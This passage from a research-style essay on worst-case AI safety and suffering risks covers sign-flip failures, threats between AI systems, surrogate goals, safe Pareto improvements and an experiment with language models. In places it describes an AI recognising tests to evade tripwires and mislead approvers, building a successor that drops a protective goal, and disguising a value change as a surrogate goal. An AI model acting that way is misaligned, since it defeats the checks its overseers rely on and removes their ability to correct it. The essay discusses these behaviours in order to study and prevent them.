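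Several of Baumann's safeguards also share a weakness. An AI that could recognise a test might avoid the tripwires, behave well during the adversarial search and mislead the humans who approve its plans. If every safeguard relied on the same mistaken account of suffering, they would all fail to protect the same victims.

### Why alignment might not be enough

Baumann argues that AI could cause s-risks even if it did what its developers wanted. Gloor gives several examples. A controlled AI might share its builders' lack of concern for unfamiliar kinds of minds, or its builders might want it to punish people they consider sinners. An AI built to maximise happiness might tolerate a great deal of suffering, because preventing it would use resources that could produce more happiness. The builders might also give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there,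 and some of the owners would enjoy hurting others.

DiGiovanni argues that alignment could either reduce or increase s-risks. Successful alignment would prevent uncontrolled AI from causing suffering in pursuit of its own goals, and it would give people more time to consider how to settle space. It could also give a powerful tool to someone cruel. DiGiovanni concludes that work on alignment is unlikely to robustly reduce s-risks.

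Baumann argues that even if aligned AI is less likely to cause s-risks, it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment research were also the most effective way to prevent them. He regards the two kinds of work as complementary, and hopes for AI that is under control and has many precautions against suffering. He expects few serious trade-offs between them because people will design these systems from scratch. That seems optimistic if developers are racing one another. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up, often in performance, to make a system safe. A company willing to accept only a small safety tax might use all of it for alignment, leaving none for precautions against suffering.

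A commenter on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* objected that general methods for aligning AI might work for any goal, including preventing s-risks, so no coincidence would be needed. The commenter compared them to Google's algorithms, which answer unrelated search queries, and to sorting methods that work on both numbers and words. Baumann agreed that this was possible in principle, but replied that in practice people will align AI with human values or some economic goal instead. He conceded that the remaining problem might then not be technical. If so, much of the work left for people worried about s-risks would be persuading developers and governments to use existing methods.

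### Could nearly aligned AI be worse than unaligned AI?

A second commenter accepted part of that objection but argued that the worst failures would not arise if nobody ever tried to align AI. In this view, the danger comes from a near miss, where alignment works in some respects and goes wrong in others. The commenter was almost certainly Gloor, because the comment mentions an earlier report by the commenter and links to the 2016 report on fail-safe measures, whose sole author is Gloor. The commenter called most of the ideas in that report inapplicable and too "clumsy", and added that many of Baumann's five areas have similar faults.

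Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, explains the danger of near misses in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). Suppose an AI's goal is to maximise V, an exact measure of everything humans value. A single error that reversed the sign would make it maximise −V, and so seek whatever humans consider worst. An AI designed only to maximise paperclips might kill everyone, but no such simple error would make torturing them its goal. DiGiovanni describes a similar, small-scale failure in which an OpenAI language model was supposed to avoid outputs that people rated poorly but, because of a bug, learned to produce as many of them as possible.

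A sign error could turn the penalty for suffering that Baumann suggests into a reward. Reversing the sign of U = G − kS gives kS − G, so the AI would try to cause suffering, and a larger k would make it pursue suffering more strongly. Yudkowsky would avoid the problem by keeping any full description of human values out of early systems, especially the parts about fates worse than death. People labelling examples for such a system could give death and anything worse than death the same "bad" label. But a system trained that way could not give extra weight to preventing the worst suffering, which is the purpose of Baumann's penalty. A separate detector that can only shut the system down seems safer, because an error in it might let a harmful plan through but would not give the AI a new goal.

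Baumann was not convinced that near misses are the main danger, because a completely misaligned AI could also create suffering as a by-product or come into conflict with aligned systems. He replied that what matters is whether alignment work makes the most dangerous designs more likely, which he did not find obvious. Even if it does, many people already work on alignment, and one more researcher might make near misses either more or less common. This uncertainty gives little reason to oppose alignment research, but good reason to study which alignment methods have the worst failures. In a comment, Gloor recommends work on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals, and on ways for AI to make the world safer without a full specification of human values.

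### Is this work easier, and will others do it?

Baumann thinks worst-case AI safety is probably somewhat easier than alignment, because avoiding certain outcomes is less ambitious than achieving a particular good one. According to Gloor, a reliably good outcome would require the right people to build the first dominant AI, know which values to give it, know how to give it those values, and guard against many other errors. Preventing an s-risk might take only one of several safeguards. But Baumann acknowledges that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how advanced AI will behave, which both kinds of work need. Preventing suffering may even be harder in one respect. A company can make an AI follow instructions without knowing which systems are conscious, but detecting suffering in digital minds requires that knowledge.

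His other practical argument is that the work will stay neglected. He expected companies to pay for alignment, because a powerful AI that does not reliably do what its users want is of little economic use, but he saw no similar incentive to prevent s-risks. The first half of this forecast has held up well. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that OpenAI and a coalition including governments have also funded such research. There is less evidence for the second half, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, covers s-risks only in an optional note.

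Some of Baumann's methods are no longer neglected, however. Dung and Mai cite both Google DeepMind and OpenAI as using several layers of protection, for reasons unrelated to s-risks. Adapting such methods to s-risks, for instance by adding a Team C, is still neglected. Adapting them is a smaller task than building them from nothing, and companies might accept it more readily.

### How much time is there?

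In 2018 Baumann expected the transition to advanced AI to be gradual, involve many actors, and take fairly long in subjective time or economic doublings. He thought this might be a reason for pessimism, since early work might have little influence on the distant result. In 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering cited work by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, suggesting that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years* (2026), Niki Dupuis, who also prioritises reducing extreme suffering, goes further and plans for just over three years ("100 megaseconds") before what Dupuis calls "the discontinuity".

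One person's plan is weak evidence about timing. Fast progress also does not strictly contradict Baumann, because if AI made the economy double every few months, many doublings would fit into a few years. But safety researchers would still have only those few years. A short transition would make it more likely that safeguards designed today fit the systems that matter, but it would leave less time to test them. It would also weaken Baumann's argument that markets will solve alignment, which he made for a gradual transition.

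### Should people who want to reduce suffering focus on AI?

In *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* (2026), CRS says the main argument for this focus is that AI may be unlike earlier technologies. Until now, intelligent humans have controlled unintelligent tools, and that would end if machines matched or surpassed human abilities. On this view, if people can still steer AI away from the worst outcomes, through technical safety or governance, they should do so before they lose the chance.

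However, expectations for AI have been exaggerated before, and some experts doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. AI might also spread slowly, as electricity and the internet did. Economic and strategic pressures may leave a small group of altruists with little influence, and AI already receives a lot of attention. Even people who agree that AI is important do not know which actions would reduce suffering. Alignment work could make misuse easier, and slowing AI development also raises difficult questions.

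Doubts about AI's abilities have weakened as systems have improved, but this progress does not clarify what to do about s-risks. The point about attention applies much more to AI as a whole than to worst-case safety, which CRS considers highly neglected.

CRS suggests taking AI seriously without letting it dominate all other work. It favours building a community around suffering-focused AI governance, which could be useful however AI develops. It also favours research on artificial suffering, cooperation between AI systems and worst-case AI safety, and wants people to be ready to act more directly if necessary. Baumann's five areas were mostly ideas for research when he listed them. If Dupuis is roughly right about the timing, that research would have to start now to be useful.

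## Threats between AI systems and the proposal of surrogate goals

Most of the safeguards described so far act on a single AI system, but a threat involves at least two agents. One agent demands resources from another and says it will otherwise do something the other wants to avoid. Carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so both would prefer that it never happened. The result can still be great harm, because threats work best when they target whatever the victim most wants to prevent. For an AI that cares about human or animal welfare, that could be the creation of vast suffering, so Baumann considers threats an important form of agential s-risk.

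### How a threat goes wrong

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threat as a game with two moves. The target first decides whether to give in and lose an amount R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, which would make the target lose a larger amount, T. A threatener that could only lose by following through would back down, and a target that knew this would always refuse. But some threateners gain by following through, for instance because it builds their reputation, and the target cannot tell which kind it faces. The target does best to give in if R is less than T times the probability that the threatener will follow through.

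Suppose a target would lose 300 units of value by giving in to a threat and 1,000 if the threat were carried out. It should give in if it puts the probability that the threatener will follow through above 30 percent. A target that puts it at 20 percent will refuse. If the threatener does follow through, the harm happens because the target misjudged its opponent, even though it reasoned correctly.

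AI systems might be able to commit to a course of action more firmly than people can, which could make such misjudgements more dangerous. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that these are incompatible. Either could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the two conflict, but the other could exploit that clause by demanding more, so both have a reason to leave it out.

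This concern has spread well beyond the few people who study s-risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists conflict as one of three main ways groups of AI systems could fail. Its 44 authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Oxford and Harvard, though they do not all endorse every claim. They argue that aligning each AI with its owner will not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. They also warn that the ability to make binding commitments helps agents trust one another but makes threats more credible. Their historical example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders could not order it. It was meant to deter attacks, but it left little chance to stop a launch once triggered.

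Some of the people who developed surrogate goals, including Caspar Oesterheld, are among the 44, so the report is not entirely independent evidence of wider interest. It also mentions the idea only briefly.

### Giving threats a harmless target

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Baumann named the idea and first published it the following year.

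Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent called Alice with a utility function U, which gives a number to every outcome according to how much she wants it. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays. To protect herself, she adds a term V that penalises the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Her new utility function is

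U′ = U + V.

If V has enough weight, Bob can demand just as much money by threatening to make the sphere. If Alice refuses and Bob follows through, he makes a platinum sphere and Alice stays alive.

The surrogate goal is not meant to help Alice resist threats. Ideally, she gives in exactly as often as before. An invented example shows what she gains. Suppose a target gives in to 60 percent of threats, at a cost of 300 each time, and that threateners always carry out the threats it refuses, at a cost to it of 1,000. Its expected loss per threat is

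0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 580.

If the surrogate goal deflects every threat and nothing else changes, refusing causes no loss under the original goal, and the expected loss falls to 0.6 × 300 = 180. This remaining loss comes from giving in, and it will grow if threats become more common. Threats would have to become more than three times as frequent to cancel the gain. If the surrogate goal deflects only half of the threats, the expected loss is 380. In both cases the loss under U′ is still 580, so the target keeps giving in as often as before.

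The proposal is mainly for AI systems, whose designers could include the surrogate goal from the start. People cannot easily change what they care about, although Baumann suggests that anger at flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal for a country's success. He also sketches a bolder version, in which the AI opposes something that would be very good by its original goals, so that a threatener who followed through would advance those goals. He calls this version particularly brittle, and it would be hard to stop the AI from working against the good outcome when nobody was threatening it.

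Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later placed surrogate goals within a broader class, safe Pareto improvements. These change agents' instructions in ways that leave every party at least as well off, however the original interaction would have gone. In another example, from DiGiovanni, two agents bargain as they otherwise would but agree that, if talks fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

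### What a surrogate goal must do

A surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's other goals when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of exactly the right size hardly ever occur, so Alice can ignore them in daily life. She could also penalise only spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat. An AI would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

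The new goal must also be separate from the old one. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a death threat would target both goals at once. Even if the goals are unrelated, Bob might threaten both to make the threat stronger. Baumann proposes making the penalty grow without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that Bob can make a bigger threat just by proposing a bigger sphere.

Bob must also believe that Alice cares about spheres, because he chooses his threat based on what he thinks she values. If he suspects a trick, he will threaten her life, and she will be no better off. Once Alice has changed her goals, she has a reason to hide the change, since revealing it invites threats. Announcing the change is therefore easier before she makes it. Advanced AI systems might avoid this problem if they could verify one another's goals by running accurate simulations.

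Finally, the surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish Alice for adopting it by attacking her original goal. If it makes them more attractive, she will face more extortion. This balance is hard to maintain because circumstances change. New mining technology could make platinum cheap, or other industries could use up the supply. Baumann would therefore look for a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten under the same conditions as the original one.

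More agents make this harder still. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to make Alice's sphere pressures only Alice, whereas a threat to kill her pressures the whole family, so Bob may prefer the death threat. If they all adopt the same surrogate goal, people whose original goals only partly overlap become exposed to threats meant for someone else. Baumann's solution is to map original goals to surrogate goals in a way that keeps the distances between them the same, so that agents with similar original goals have similar surrogate goals. But everyone would have to use the same mapping, and some would have reasons to cheat, for instance by picking a rare surrogate goal that few threateners would target.

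### What the threatener knows

*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) adds two obstacles, one of which is private information. Bob may know something that makes Alice's original goal a better target than the surrogate, such as an easy way to kill her, and Alice cannot account for this if she does not know about it. She could make threats against the surrogate goal more attractive as a precaution, but this weakens her bargaining position.

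The other obstacle is that two of the requirements are in tension, because the better a surrogate goal avoids interfering with other goals, the less credible it becomes. People infer what an agent values largely from what it does. For example, constantly avoiding danger shows that an agent wants to live, but an agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. Alice could use some resources to prevent spheres to prove that she cares about them, or designers could make an AI's goals visible to everyone.

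Baumann's 2019 model puts numbers on the problem of private information. Let θ<sub>O</sub> and θ<sub>S</sub> be the threatener's payoffs from carrying out a threat against the original goal and the surrogate goal. Only the threatener knows them, and it targets the surrogate goal if θ<sub>S</sub> is higher. If p is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat, the target's expected gain from having a surrogate goal is

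p × T × P(θ<sub>S</sub> > θ<sub>O</sub>).

However, the target also loses bargaining power whenever θ<sub>S</sub> is higher, because the threatener then loses less by carrying out the threat. In one example, both payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is higher by μ for the surrogate goal. The table gives results from Baumann's formulas for a fully credible threat.

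| Extra appeal of the surrogate threat (μ) | Threats deflected | Expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Each step deflects fewer additional threats than the last, while the bargaining loss keeps rising. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile in some cases but plausibly is if T is large. Because the gain is proportional to T and the bargaining loss does not depend on it, surrogate goals are most worthwhile in the model when the threatened harm is enormous, as it would be in an s-risk. But the model assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal.

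*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) presents a companion model in which the threatener is unsure how vulnerable each goal is. A threatener that especially wants to avoid wasting a threat on an invulnerable target will prefer to threaten the goal it understands better, which is probably the original one. In one version, the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but its estimate for the surrogate goal is typically off by a factor of about seven in either direction. The threatener will then switch to the surrogate goal only if that goal's median vulnerability is more than seven times the original's. That would be a severe loss of bargaining power, though Baumann does not know whether real threateners have such preferences. Uncertainty about the surrogate goal would make that goal a more attractive target for a threatener that likes to gamble.

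### Would the agent keep the goal?

Yudkowsky considered a similar idea independently in 2017 and rejected it. In Yudkowsky's version, designers add a term to the AI's goals that treats a meaningless piece of paper as the worst thing that could exist. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with paper instead of torturing people, and extortionists would threaten to produce the paper. But the AI would notice that anyone who might produce the paper would do so only because the AI objects to it. To prevent this, it would build a successor without the added term, which would remove the protection.

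Baumann accepts that this incentive exists and adds another. Once Alice truly dreads platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate as she had to protect her life with the first. He suggests that she could care about keeping her new utility function for its own sake, but says it is unclear how to build this into an AI. Forbidding all later changes would be crude, because some might be justified. Baumann also points to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. If the best policy includes taking threats involving spheres seriously, such an agent will do so without changing its goals.

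Yudkowsky mentions another possible fix: choosing an event that would happen at least once unless the AI prevented it, which it could easily do. The AI would then have a reason to keep the goal, because dropping the goal would not stop the event. This might also ease the tension between credibility and non-interference, since others could watch the AI use a few resources to prevent the event.

### Would harmless threats make everyone bolder?

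In 2021 a critic on the discussion forum LessWrong raised a different problem. Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements are meant to make conflict less harmful while everyone bargains as if it were as harmful as before. The critic argued that once people know conflict has become less harmful, they have a reason to bargain more aggressively.

The critic's example involves bandits who stop a merchant's caravan. If the bandits are armed, the merchant gets 3 by telling the caravan to give in and −2 by telling it to resist. The bandits could instead come unarmed, on the understanding that the caravan will treat them as if they were armed. If the caravan then gives in, each side gets 4, compared with 3 when the bandits are armed. But if the merchant has sent a caravan that resists, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1. Merchants will therefore start to send caravans that resist,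 and bandits who can commit first will keep their weapons.

Oesterheld agreed that this problem matters and replied that he and Conitzer already knew of it. It would arise, for example, if someone who planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years made many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan. But Oesterheld thinks it is avoidable if a representative makes all the relevant decisions. Two people in a dispute could send lawyers and pay them as if the harmless penalties were real losses. Even if a client begged the lawyer to be tougher, the lawyer would have a financial reason to refuse. Oesterheld admits that clients might hire more aggressive lawyers in the first place. AI developers could similarly train more aggressive systems, possibly without noticing why those systems had become more successful.

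### A test on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. Their surrogate goal was to stop people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A method succeeds if the model gives in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary one.

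Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a decision in a fresh conversation that does not mention surrogate goals.
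- A variant of that procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to the desired responses, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested for side effects in 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, shifting the probability that a model would act to save the money by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning shifted it by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by a little over 5, or by more than 10 if the model could not reason before answering.

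The method works because the model making the final decision does not know that the threat is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a model that knew might be less inclined to give in. A more capable system might work this out, and the experiment cannot show whether it would, because it used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old by 2026. These models also needed detailed prompts to behave sensibly. In early trials, some never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones.

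The study tested only how targets respond, not whether real threateners would switch to the harmless threat. A threatener would have had no reason to switch, because the models were meant to respond equally to both kinds of threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest creating a reason by making the AI slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if a threatener failed to notice the surrogate goal and made an ordinary threat, the AI would be more likely to refuse and suffer the harm.

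### Open questions about safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda starts with the question of when agents would agree to a safe Pareto improvement. By definition, such an improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if all take part, but an agent may still have reasons to refuse. It may fear that others will demand more once it has agreed, or that those who don't take part will bargain harder against it. Agents may also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the dispute they were trying to avoid.

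*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, summarises a partial answer from 2024. If agents are sufficiently transparent to one another, each has its own incentive to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. They can use strategies that guarantee each of them at least the trade it likes least, which is better than a war. The result assumes that agents commit independently, can verify how others would have responded to different commitments, and have certain expectations of those who refuse to take part. DiGiovanni wants to find out how much of the result holds without these assumptions, and says that one of the original algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation.

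It is also unclear what it means to bargain "as before". Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the opponent would refuse. Its demand does not depend on the opponent's choice, but the prospect of a safer conflict has still raised it. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. If it does, AI systems may need surrogate goals before anyone makes other decisions about how they will bargain. Otherwise, someone with nothing to lose from the threats would set the demands.

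Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. Forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval seems sensible, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks it would add little risk. However, a misaligned AI might then present some other change of values as a surrogate goal, so developers would need a way to tell the difference.

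The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and does not know how well the results will apply to future systems. The agenda leaves some less urgent theory to future AI research assistants, though DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with substantial background material.
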